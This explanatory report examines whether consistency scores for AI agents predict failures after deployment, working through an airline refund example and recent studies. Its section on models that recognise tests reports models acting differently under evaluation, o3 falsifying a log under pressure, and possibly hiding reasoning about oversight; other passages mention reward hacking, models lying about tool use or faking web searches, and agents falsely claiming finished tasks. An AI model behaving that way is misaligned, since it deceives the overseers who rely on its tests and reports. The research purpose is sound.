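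The airline can correct for a different mix of requests if it knows the failure rate for each type and those rates stay the same in deployment. But they may change, since a test agent might search a saved copy of the booking system, while the live agent has to deal with time-outs and records that other people are editing. Live tasks may also be longer. If an agent has a 99 per cent chance of getting each step right, independently of the other steps, it will complete 82 per cent of 20-step tasks without a mistake, but only 13 per cent of 200-step tasks.

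An agent's permissions mainly affect how much harm its failures do. Suppose an airline has one agent that drafts refunds for a clerk to approve and another that pays them directly. The two could make identical mistakes and get identical stability scores, but the clerk would catch some of the first agent's mistakes before the airline lost any money.

Users also adapt to the system. If an agent wrongly approves a certain refund once in 100 attempts, two of its decisions on that request will agree 98 per cent of the time. A customer who tries 100 times still has a 63 per cent chance of getting the money, and can then tell other people which wording worked.

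### Rankings on unseen tasks

A buyer hopes the system that came first in a test will also do best on other tasks. Patel, Shyalika and colleagues (2026), in *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge*, checked this for agents that help maintain industrial equipment. All teams in the competition used the same model, Llama 3 70B. In the planning track they rewrote the instructions for planning a task, and in the execution track they rewrote the software that carried out a plan. Scores on the public leaderboard came from 11 tasks. The organisers then ran each team's best entry on 11 hidden tasks involving new types of equipment.

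The rank correlation between public and hidden scores was 0.69 for the 20 planning teams and −0.13 for the 13 execution teams. The team that led the public execution leaderboard fell from eight of 11 tasks to five, while two others rose from five to seven.

*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) concludes that public execution scores do not predict hidden performance, but 13 teams are too few to establish that. The paper puts the 95 per cent interval at roughly −0.64 to 0.45 and treats the result as only suggestive. With 11 tasks, chance alone could give a team's score a standard deviation of up to 15 points. If the teams differed little in ability, the public ranking was mostly noise and would have predicted a second set of tasks poorly even with the same equipment.

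The planning result is firmer, although with 20 teams the interval still runs from about 0.35 to 0.87. Planning scores also fell by an average of 11.3 points from the public tasks to the hidden ones. Some of that fall was to be expected, because luck probably helped each team's best entry on the public tasks.

These correlations concern benchmark scores, and nobody in the competition tested whether a stability score would carry over better. A hidden test has fixed tasks and no customers, so it approximates the change in requests that comes with deployment but leaves out most of the other changes. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* also cites work by Bandel and colleagues in which rank correlations between six agent benchmarks ranged from 0.32 to 0.85. Agents' rankings on one benchmark can therefore help a buyer predict their rankings on another, but how much they help depends heavily on which two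 benchmarks are compared.

### Questionnaires and behaviour

Some researchers give language models personality questionnaires, hoping that the answers to a few questions will predict how the models behave. Two studies from 2026 compared the answers with separate measurements of behaviour, and stability scores need the same kind of check.

For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about habits language models are known for, such as needless refusals and unrequested disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times, each time in a new conversation. The resulting scores on five traits were highly repeatable, with correlations of at least 0.965 between runs.

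Contreras then collected 2,500 replies from the same models to ordinary requests, and 151 people rated 300 of them for the same five traits. The correlation between a model's description of itself and the human ratings averaged 0.09, with an interval of −0.07 to 0.18. Noise in the ratings doesn't explain the low average, since it would still have allowed correlations of 0.55 to 0.78, depending on the trait. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but the raters found it slightly more guarded than average.

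Verbosity was a partial exception at 0.40, but with only 25 models the interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70. The models' answers still hardly predicted how many words they wrote (0.12).

The choice of rater mattered too. On responsiveness, a broad measure of how helpfully a model adapts to its user, the questionnaire correlated at 0.53 with the ratings of three judge models, but at only 0.18 with those of people. A company that checked the questionnaire only against judge models might have concluded that it worked. (The difference between the two correlations is only just significant, at p = 0.04, and Contreras made no correction for testing several traits.)

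Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, had more success by asking about the exact behaviour they planned to measure. They gave 11 models four tasks: a card game that measures risk-taking, a test of whether a model gives in to social pressure, a test of whether its stated confidence is honest, and a test of implicit bias. Before each task, the model answered questions about what it intended to do. They ran every model under 54 conditions, varying settings such as temperature, and checked whether a model's behaviour changed along with its answers.

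Excluding implicit bias, the average correlation between answers to the questions and behaviour on the task was 0.40 when both were in the same conversation, which is within the usual range for people. Answers to questions about the Big Five, the broad personality traits that psychologists use most, barely predicted behaviour on the same tasks, with correlations of at most 0.07.

In real use, a model's context seldom includes its questionnaire answers, so the team repeated the experiment with the questions and the task in separate conversations. The last two columns of the table give the correlation between the two versions, for the answers and for the behaviour.

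| Task | Prediction, same conversation | Prediction, separate conversations | Answers repeat | Behaviour repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Giving in to pressure | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.59 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

A model's answers to questions about social pressure were fairly consistent across conversations, but its behaviour was not, so the answers could not predict how it would behave. Kocielnik and colleagues explain that the questions had acted as a mild instruction. After a model had considered a policy of agreeing or disagreeing with others, it tended to follow that policy for the rest of the conversation, but the influence did not carry over to a new one.

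When a behaviour was stable, a model's answers still predicted it in a separate conversation, but sometimes in the opposite direction to what the answers suggested. On implicit bias, a model that stated a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes produced more of them. With the tasks pooled, only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, gave answers that predicted their behaviour in a separate conversation.

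Asking the models to play particular characters made their answers more repeatable across conversations in three-quarters of the cases, but it did not make the behaviour of any additional model predictable. A developer could therefore make a model's questionnaire answers more stable without learning anything more about what the model will do.

Even the stability of the answers depends on what a tester varies. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, gave questionnaires to 25 open models and collected over two million responses. Reordering the questions alone sometimes shifted the scores considerably. Models with over 400 billion parameters still had standard deviations above 0.3 on a five-point scale. Letting a model reason first or see the earlier conversation sometimes made its answers vary more. Contreras got near-perfect repeatability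 by asking each item alone, in the same words, and averaging many runs. Both findings can therefore be true, but live conversations are more like the varied conditions.

### Models that recognise tests

A model that behaves differently when it recognises a test can produce the same misleading result on every run. Suppose a model refuses every harmful request when it recognises the test, but only 90 per cent of them otherwise. Its refusals in the test will be perfectly consistent, and repeating the test will not reveal the 10 per cent of harmful requests that it fails to refuse elsewhere.

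Today's models can often tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In every family of commercial models, the newest did best. The figures depend somewhat on the choice of transcripts. In a separate experiment on real-use transcripts, differences between the models that wrote them accounted for 11 per cent of the variation in how test-like the transcripts seemed. Li and colleagues partly correct for this.

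Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI measured a larger difference in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They simulated traffic by taking real conversations and having GPT-5.2 write the last reply again. They had GPT-5.2 classify its own transcripts, and separately searched its reasoning for remarks that it was in a test of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend). Scheming means secretly working against the developers' or users' wishes, and reward hacking means satisfying a grader without doing the task.

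| Source of transcripts | Classed as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test |
|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT traffic | 5.4% | 0.018% |
| Simulated traffic | 5.1% | 0.007% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% |

Tests were often recognisable by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations that GPT-5.2 mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

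A model can also mention tests more often after training that has nothing to do with alignment tests. In figures from September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported such a rise in OpenAI's o3. *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight*, a post for OpenAI (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), also discusses it. Over one stretch of training meant to make o3 more capable, the share of alignment-test samples in which it mentioned an alignment test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. The share stayed at zero on capability tests.

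An auditor cannot conclude that a model is unaware of a test because it doesn't mention one, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes the same point about its own results. In the reward-hacking tests, GPT-5.2 could recognise every transcript as a test when asked, but it seldom mentioned an alignment test while doing the task. Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe a harder case, in which o3 was under pressure to falsify a log. Between the end of that stretch of training and the model's release, the share of samples with reasoning about graders or oversight fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent, and the share with falsification or similar misconduct fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. The researchers can't yet say whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight.

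*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) points out that a model may internally represent the difference between a test and real use, yet act the same in both. If its behaviour does change, it might be more careful when it expects a grader, or less careful when it believes that nothing it does is real. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) therefore recommends measuring behaviour on the same task in two forms, one that the model recognises as a test and one that resembles real use. In the example of harmful requests, the difference would be ten percentage points. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that o3's thoughts about being tested did affect how often it misbehaved.

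### Failures too rare to appear in a test

A failure can also stay hidden because the test is too small. If a system fails with probability $p$ on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5 per cent. Taking logarithms gives

$$n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx -3,$$

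and since $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small, the bound is about $3/n$.

After 300 runs without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is still about 1 per cent, or 10,000 failures in a million tasks. Lowering that bound to one in a million would take about three million runs without a failure. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, apply the same calculation to a sample of 100,000 conversations, which has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one failure if the failure rate is 0.003 per cent.

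Repeating the same task is a poor way to reach a large $n$. Suppose a tester runs ten tasks 30 times each to get the 300 runs. If the system's errors are systematic, the repeats add no information, so the test has only ten trials and the upper bound on the share of tasks the system fails is 26 per cent. Running 300 different tasks once each would give the 1 per cent bound, provided the tester drew them at random from the tasks that matter. A consistency test needs repetition, so it uses up runs that could have covered more tasks.

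The bound applies only to the kind of failure the tester checked for, so finding no contradictions in 300 pairs of answers puts a bound on the contradiction rate but not on the error rate.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe a method, developed mostly at Anthropic, for forecasting failures that a small test would miss. A request that has not yet caused a failure may still have had a real chance of causing one. They therefore estimate the probability that each request produces the unwanted behaviour, then look at how the highest of these probabilities grows as the number of requests increases.

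Suppose the worst of 100 requests has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous answer, or $10^{-6}$, and the worst of 1,000 has a chance of $10^{-4}$. Making the set ten times larger has reduced the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes that each further tenfold increase will do the same. The exponent for 10,000 requests is then 2.67, which is a chance of about 1 in 460, and for 100,000 requests it is 1.78, or about 1 in 60. (In practice, Jones and colleagues fit this trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test set.)

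The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the probability for the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual probability 86 per cent of the time. This is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1 in 1,000 counts as accurate if the true figure is anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. Across all test sizes, 72 per cent of forecasts were within a factor of ten. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high.

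Most of these results concern the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which the researchers could calculate without sampling. In a smaller experiment, they sampled at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 requests and counted a reply as a success if it included a key piece of information. The method correctly predicted 75 per cent of the time whether at least one request would succeed more often than not.

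Repeated runs help distinguish a request that fails once in 100 attempts from one that never fails, as long as a grader can recognise the failures.

In the study by Jones and colleagues, "deployment" meant a larger set of requests from the same generator. They therefore tested how failures increase with volume, but not what happens when users ask for different things or change their requests in response to the model. Their largest forecasts covered 500,000 requests, while popular models handle billions a day.

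### Forecasts from real traffic

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI come closest to forecasting behaviour in live use. They took users' conversations with an existing ChatGPT model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the next model write the reply. A grader model counted various kinds of misbehaviour in these replies, and the rates served as forecasts. After the new model's release, the same grader examined its real conversations.

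The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the team tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content and lying about tool use. The team fixed its forecasts before looking at the live rates, but the forecasts reflect a change it made to its software after the release.

Across 60 combinations of model and type of misbehaviour, the forecast and live rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This makes the forecasts look more accurate than they were, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, using the previous model's rates as the forecast did about as well as the simulation. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but it was no more accurate on average.

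The simulation beat the no-change forecast in 8 of 11 cases where a category's live rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of 9 where the change was smaller. In 13 comparisons with OpenAI's standard set of difficult prompts, the simulation predicted the direction of the larger changes correctly 12 times, and the prompts did so 7 times. Those prompts come from real conversations that had caused trouble before, so they are a poor guide to how often trouble occurs.

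The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the live rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and live systems. If the systems had matched, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Changes in what users asked mattered less over these few months.

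Using the same grader before and after release makes the comparison fair, but both rates will omit any kind of misbehaviour that the grader fails to detect. The forecasts also exclude company accounts, conversations with attached files, and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would have only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

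Agents are harder to simulate because their actions depend on files and websites that may have changed since the original conversation. Williams and colleagues had a language model invent the tools' responses, then asked another model to pick out the real transcript from pairs of real and simulated ones. The second model chose the simulated transcript 11.6 per cent of the time at first, and 49.5 per cent when the simulator could consult resources such as a copy of the original code. An even split is the best possible result, but it shows only that the simulation looks real, not that it predicts failures.

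Misbehaviour rates in deployment also changed while a model was in use. For the typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more during a single model's deployment than between successive models. Updates to the system prompt may explain part of this variation.

Outside auditors rarely have access to private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll repeated the exercise with five OpenAI models and WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. For each kind of misbehaviour, they ranked the models by their rates on WildChat and in live use. The rank correlation averaged 0.57 over 18 categories. Old public chats could therefore help someone compare models, at least for ordinary conversation. For six kinds of misbehaviour in agents' work, such as claiming to have finished a task, the errors were about 37 times larger.

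### Stability scores and live incidents

Neither these studies nor the earlier ones on consistency, contradiction and drift compare stability scores with complaints, staff overrides or incidents in a live service. Companies that keep both test results and incident records may have made the comparison privately.

The published work covers only parts of the link between test scores and behaviour in deployment. Williams and colleagues predict outcomes in live use from a rate of graded misbehaviour rather than a consistency or drift score. Mancoridis and Hitzig do use a consistency score, but their outcome is a set of medical mistakes from simulated conversations. Leshin and colleagues' monitor detected a provider's change of hardware, which does not show that any customer was worse off.

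Higher consistency scores could also correlate with fewer complaints even if the more consistent agents make just as many errors. Customers who compare their cases will notice when an agent approves one refund and denies an identical one, and some of them will complain. If the agent wrongly denies both, they have less reason to suspect a mistake and are less likely to complain.

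## How to test whether a stability score predicts failures in deployment

An airline could use its own refund requests to test whether stability scores predict live failures. Suppose it receives 10,000 requests a month. For each one, an assistant decides five times, independently, whether to pay, and the airline issues the majority decision. The stability score records whether the five decisions agree or split. The airline wants to know how likely the majority decision is to be wrong when the five agree and when they split.

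### The decision the score will serve

The airline might use the score to pass doubtful requests to staff, to choose between assistants, or to raise an alarm when the service changes. Each use depends on a different claim about the score, so evidence for one claim gives little support to the others.

| Use | Claim to test | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Passing requests to staff | The assistant is wrong more often when its decisions split | Requests decided by one assistant |
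| Choosing an assistant | Steadier assistants make fewer wrong decisions after release | Many assistants |
| Raising an alarm | Errors rise when the score changes | Many weeks of one service |

The airline can test the first claim within a month or two, because it has thousands of requests to compare. But it will only ever use a few assistants, so it can hardly test the second claim without help.

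Alarms are hard to test because quality may seldom fall. If it fell three times in a year and the alarm caught every fall, the 95 per cent lower bound on the alarm's detection rate would still be only 37 per cent. The airline could get more cases by planting faults, such as an outdated refund policy, in a copy of the service that no customer uses. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, describe this kind of error injection as a form of accelerated testing, which engineers use when failures are too rare to wait for. The test would measure how well the alarm detects faults like the planted ones, but real faults may be different.

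Pan and colleagues argue that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence. For passing requests to staff, the airline might write a claim specific enough to be proved false: "On refund requests in English under the current policy, the assistant is wrong at least three times as often when its decisions disagree as when they agree, even among requests of the same type."

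### Fixing the score and choosing the outcome

The airline should write down the prompts, the temperature, the number of runs, the rule for what counts as agreement, and the planned analysis before anyone knows which decisions were wrong. Otherwise an analyst can keep trying scores until one appears to predict failures. With 20 independent scores that predict nothing, the chance that at least one passes a test at p < 0.05 is 64 per cent. Real scores are correlated, which lowers that figure, but their results can still differ considerably. Mehta's three measures of consistency ranked the same four coding models in three different orders.

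The most direct outcome to measure is a wrong decision, as judged by people who know the refund policy. Reviewers should see the request and the customer's records, but not the assistant's decision or whether the assistant split. A reviewer who knows about a split will probably look harder for a mistake, which would make the score seem to predict mistakes better than it does. If staff correct some decisions before customers hear them, the airline also has to keep the original decisions.

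Reviewers' mistakes can also distort the measured error rate. If the assistant is wrong on 3 per cent of requests and a reviewer misjudges 2 per cent at random, the measured error rate will be 4.9 per cent. Two reviewers per request, with a third to settle disagreements, would remove most of this excess.

An error count can mislead when some errors cost far more than others. Pan and colleagues estimate risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its average severity. If an assistant gets 5 per cent of requests wrong, at an average cost of $40 per error, its errors cost an average of $2 per request. If another gets 2 per cent wrong, at $300 per error, the average is $6. A stability score that perfectly predicted the number of errors would rank the second assistant higher, although its errors cost three times as much per request.

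Appeals are easier to count than audited errors, but they are a poor measure of failure on their own. Customers who wrongly receive a refund don't appeal, and many who are wrongly denied one give up. Inconsistency can also prompt appeals by itself, so a stability score might predict reversals on appeal without predicting errors. The airline should record reversals and audited errors separately.

### Auditing requests that looked stable

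Suppose the five decisions agree on 9,000 of the month's requests and split on the other 1,000. The airline needs to audit requests from both groups. If it audited only the 1,000, it would never see an error that the assistant made five times out of five, and it could not tell whether split decisions were any worse than unanimous ones.

Instead, the airline draws 300 requests at random from each group. Reviewers find 9 wrong decisions among the unanimous requests and 90 among the split ones.

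| | Requests | Audited | Wrong | Error rate | Estimated errors in the month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 9,000 | 300 | 9 | 3% | 270 |
| Split | 1,000 | 300 | 90 | 30% | 300 |
| Total | 10,000 | 600 | 99 | 5.7% | 570 |

The total error rate is 5.7 per cent, because unanimous requests are nine times as common and so must get nine times the weight. Without this weighting, the estimate would be 99 out of 600, or 16.5 per cent.

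The score is useful in this example because staff who review every split request will catch about 53 per cent of the errors while looking at a tenth of the requests. At ten minutes per review, they will find an error about every 33 minutes, compared with every 333 minutes for unanimous requests. But they will miss the other 47 per cent of errors, which occur in unanimous requests.

Most of the uncertainty in the estimate comes from the unanimous group, because each error found there represents 30 errors in the month. The 95 per cent interval for total errors is roughly 390 to 750. With the same 600 reviews, auditing about 460 unanimous requests and 140 split ones would narrow that interval by about an eighth. An airline that mainly wants to know its total error rate should therefore spend most of its reviews on unanimous requests, even though they look safest.

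The airline needs fewer reviews to compare the two groups when their failure rates are far apart. Three hundred reviews from each group are ample to distinguish 3 per cent from 30 per cent, but the airline would need about 750 from each to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing 3 per cent from 6 per cent.

### Whether the score adds anything

A score can predict errors and still be useless if the airline already knows something that predicts them better. Suppose 2,000 of the month's requests cite medical grounds and the other 8,000 concern cancelled flights. The assistant's decisions split on 800 of the medical requests and 200 of the others. It is wrong on 20 per cent of the medical requests and 2 per cent of the others, whether or not its decisions split.

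Split decisions would then be wrong 16.4 per cent of the time and unanimous ones 4.4 per cent. The score would predict errors, but it would add nothing once the airline knew the type of request. Staff would catch 164 errors by reviewing the 1,000 split requests, compared with 200 by reviewing 1,000 medical requests chosen at random.

The airline should therefore compare split and unanimous decisions within each type of request, and do so separately for each assistant. If one assistant both splits more and errs more than another, pooling their requests will produce a correlation between splits and errors even if splits don't predict errors for either assistant alone.

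For choosing between assistants, the obvious rival to a stability score is accuracy on a test. Let $r_{SF}$ be the correlation across assistants between stability and live failure rate, $r_{AF}$ the correlation between test accuracy and failure rate, and $r_{SA}$ the correlation between stability and accuracy. The correlation between stability and failures among equally accurate assistants, called a partial correlation, is

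$$r_{SF\cdot A}=\frac{r_{SF}-r_{SA}\,r_{AF}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{SA}^2)(1-r_{AF}^2)}}.$$

Suppose stability has a correlation of −0.5 with failures, so steadier assistants tend to fail less. If accuracy has a correlation of −0.8 with failures and 0.6 with stability, the partial correlation between stability and failures, controlling for accuracy, is −0.02 / 0.48, or about −0.04. A buyer who knew an assistant's accuracy would learn almost nothing more about its failures from the stability score.

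This adjustment works only if the accuracy test is long enough. A short test measures accuracy noisily, so the stability score can seem to improve predictions of failure merely because it is a second rough measure of accuracy.

### Noise in the score and the outcome

The airline also has to know how repeatable its measurements are. Yagubyan split each agent's ten runs of a task in half, and the consistency scores from the two halves had a correlation of 0.66. If that figure describes sets of five runs, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of about 0.80 for all ten. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) ran each of 432 combinations of task and settings five times. Among genuine attempts, run-to-run noise accounted for about 54 per cent of the variance in scores, so a single run would have a reliability of 0.46 and an average of five runs would have a reliability of 0.81.

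Repeating runs reduces only one source of error. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, separated several sources in 30,859 runs from 22 benchmarks. Their method, called generalizability theory, estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from the model, the tasks, the scaffold, and combinations of these. For a ranking of models, the reliability is

$$\frac{V_M}{V_M+\dfrac{V_{MT}}{t}+\dfrac{V_{MS}}{s}+\dfrac{V_e}{ts}}.$$

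Here $V_M$ is the variance between models, $V_{MT}$ measures how much models differ in which tasks suit them, $V_{MS}$ measures how much they differ in which scaffolds suit them, and $V_e$ is the remaining noise. The test uses $t$ tasks and $s$ scaffolds. If $V_M$ and $V_{MS}$ are equal, a test with one scaffold cannot have a reliability above 0.5, however many tasks it includes. With three scaffolds, the limit rises to 0.75.

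Hardy and colleagues found reliabilities of 0.935 to 0.994 for rankings of complete systems, each a model in a particular scaffold, but only 0.148 to 0.841 for rankings of the models themselves. With the same scaffolds, adding any number of tasks would have raised the reliability of a model ranking by at most 0.097. These figures concern success rates, and stability scores could behave differently. The airline still has good reason to test the complete assistant it means to deploy, and to distrust a vendor's score for the same model in other software.

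Another problem is that live errors come in clusters. One misread policy can produce hundreds of wrong decisions in a week. Pan and colleagues show the effect with 479 disengagements, in which self-driving cars left autonomous mode during tests on California roads. Waymo's disengagement rate per mile seemed to be falling, with an estimated monthly trend of −0.021 and a standard error of 0.011, assuming independent events. Allowing for the extra variation in the monthly counts raised the standard error to 0.016, and the trend was no longer distinguishable from zero.

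The same example shows why complaints should be measured per refund request. If an airline's complaints and refund requests both double in August, its complaint rate hasn't changed.

### Why a few models are not enough

A researcher who compares ten assistants and finds a correlation of 0.6 between instability and live failures has learned less than it appears. The usual way to calculate an interval for a correlation $r$ is to convert it to

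$$z=\tfrac12\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r},$$

which has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n-3}$ for $n$ independent models. For $r = 0.6$ and $n = 10$, $z$ is 0.69 and its standard error is 0.38. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and converting back gives a 95 per cent interval of about −0.05 to 0.89. The data are compatible with no relation at all and with a very strong one.

The same formula shows how many models a study needs. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of a given size at the usual 5 per cent level, it needs

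$$n=\left(\frac{1.96+0.84}{z}\right)^2+3.$$

That comes to about 29 models for a correlation of 0.5 and 85 for one of 0.3.

Noise increases the number of models a study needs because it lowers the observed correlation. If the true correlation is 0.5, the stability score has a reliability of 0.8 and the failure rate has a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation will be about 0.32, which takes about 76 models to detect. Correcting for noise raises the estimated correlation but widens its confidence interval by the same factor, so the study still needs as many models.

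Related models provide less evidence than independent ones. A sample of thirty models might contain five similar versions from each of six developers. If stability scores correlate at 0.7 between models from the same developer, and failure rates do too, the thirty models provide about as much evidence as ten independent ones.

Few companies could get access to 29 unrelated assistants and audit the live decisions of each. A group of airlines could pool their results if they used the same score and the same definition of a wrong decision. The analysis would also have to account for differences between their refund policies.

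### Later dates and other sites

A threshold chosen using January's requests will tend to look best on those requests. The airline should therefore fix the threshold, apply it to requests from April to June, and then try it on requests in another language or at another airline.

Patel and colleagues propose three such tests for rankings of agents. The easiest uses a random set of held-out tasks, a harder one holds out a whole category of tasks, and the hardest changes details such as wording and names. They consider failing the easiest test strong evidence against a ranking, but passing it uninformative. In one maintenance benchmark they describe, agents passed 84.1 per cent of tasks about bearings but 42.7 per cent of those about motors. In another comparison from the same benchmark, replacing precise requests with vague ones like those operators write cut the pass rate from 80.6 to 48.6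 per cent.

Their paper also states the conditions under which they would publish that their position had been refuted, which is rare and welcome. One condition is too lenient because it treats a rank correlation below 0.85 between familiar and unfamiliar tasks as support for the view that rankings don't carry over. With short tests, noise alone could push the correlation below 0.85 even if every agent's true rank stayed the same. The airline should therefore compare its results with the highest correlation its measurements allow.

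### What would refute the claim

To refute a claim, a study has to rule out every effect large enough to matter. A result that is not statistically significant does not do this by itself. In the example of ten assistants, a correlation of zero would have a confidence interval from about −0.63 to 0.63. If the airline would act on a correlation of 0.3 or more and found a correlation of zero, it would need about 43 independent assistants to reject the claim.

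To support using the score to pass requests to staff, the airline claimed that split decisions are wrong at least three times as often as unanimous ones. It should drop this claim if the April to June requests give a 95 per cent interval for that ratio, among requests of the same type, that lies entirely below three. It should also stop using the score if an existing rule, such as reviewing all medical requests, catches more errors for the same amount of work. It might set a separate limit on serious errors among unanimous decisions, since a few very expensive ones could outweigh all the errors the score catches.

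Evidence about one version of the assistant may not apply to the next. Pan and colleagues advise documenting every change to a prompt, policy, model, tool or workflow and retesting whatever it affects. The same applies to changes to the score itself, such as a new temperature or judge model.

Repeating the full study after each small update would be too expensive, so the airline can start with a short audit. Suppose that 3 per cent of unanimous decisions were wrong in the original study. After an update, reviewers check 100 unanimous decisions, and the airline repeats the full study if they find eight or more errors. If the error rate is still 3 per cent, the audit will trigger an unnecessary repeat about once in a hundred updates. If the rate has risen to 10 per cent, the audit will detect the rise 79 per cent of the time. It would miss most smaller rises, so a new model or a new refund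 policy should trigger the full study whatever the audit finds.

### A screen for confidence

The closest precedent is *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (Cacioli, 2026), though it tests a different kind of score. Its screen sorts models by whether their expressions of confidence are usable. The idea comes from clinical psychology, where personality questionnaires include scales that detect unusable patterns of answers, such as agreeing with everything.

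Twenty models each answered 524 questions. After each answer, the model chose whether to keep or withdraw it and whether to bet on it. Cacioli's screen classified 14 models as valid, three as indeterminate and three as invalid, based on their choices to keep or withdraw answers and on the correct answers. Cacioli then checked how well each model's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones. The average AUROC was 0.624 for valid models, 0.554 for indeterminate ones and 0.357 for invalid ones.

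These differences matter to a company that acts only on a model's more confident answers. When Cacioli kept the 70 per cent of answers in which each model was most confident, accuracy rose by an average of 3.1 percentage points for valid models and fell by 0.8 for invalid ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the invalid models, kept 96.6 per cent of its answers and was as accurate on those as on the ones it withdrew.

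DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest AUROC in the study, 0.031, because it withdrew most of its right answers and kept mostly wrong ones. A company that used the model's confidence to choose answers would therefore choose mostly wrong ones. But reversing the model's choices would give an AUROC of 0.969, far better than any other model's, so its confidence was highly informative for anyone who knew to reverse it. Without DeepSeek-R1, the average AUROC for invalid models rises to 0.520, which is close to guessing.

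Cacioli checked the result by randomly splitting the questions in half 1,000 times, using one half to classify the models with the screen and the other to calculate AUROC. The airline could do the same. The valid models did better in every split, although the median difference was 1.77 standard deviations, compared with 2.81 in the full sample. Cacioli used code to apply the screen's thresholds, which left less room for judgement. An earlier study had classified one borderline model, Gemma 3 1B, as invalid. The code classified it as indeterminate, and this change alone raised the full-sample difference from 2.09 to 2.81.

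The study involved no customers and provides limited evidence about deployment, and Cacioli acknowledges most of its limitations. The screen and the outcome come from the same benchmark and measure nearly the same thing, whether confidence goes with correctness. Splitting the questions shows that the result repeats on similar questions, but not that it holds at a later time or in other settings. The 20 models come from seven families, and only three of the models were invalid.

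Good overall results also hid poor results on some groups of questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest overall AUROC of the 20 models, 0.717, but scored 0.485 on one of the six groups. Claude Haiku 4.5, also classified as valid, scored 0.466 on another. An airline that validated its score on all refund requests together could similarly miss that the score fails on medical ones.

### What the rules require

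The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle", according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. This requirement ties consistency to accuracy, unlike most stability scores. An assistant that gives the same wrong answer every time would pass a run-to-run test but would not be consistently accurate.

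Article 15 also requires providers to state their systems' accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. It doesn't specify which metrics to use, but it asks the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the provisions on robustness.

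Article 9 comes closer to requiring validation. As *Requirements for high-risk AI systems* reproduces it, providers must test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" before release. That would stop a provider from choosing its score after seeing the results. But neither article requires evidence that the chosen metric predicts failures in use, so a provider could set a threshold for a stability score in advance and meet it without knowing whether it does.

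The EU has postponed these requirements, partly because technical standards were late, according to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The National Law Review, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), reports new dates of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus (Proposal November 2025)* (2026), which describes the plan before its adoption, gives the earlier date for uses such as recruitment, education and law enforcement, and the later date for AI in regulated products. An airline's refund assistant would probably not count as high-risk.

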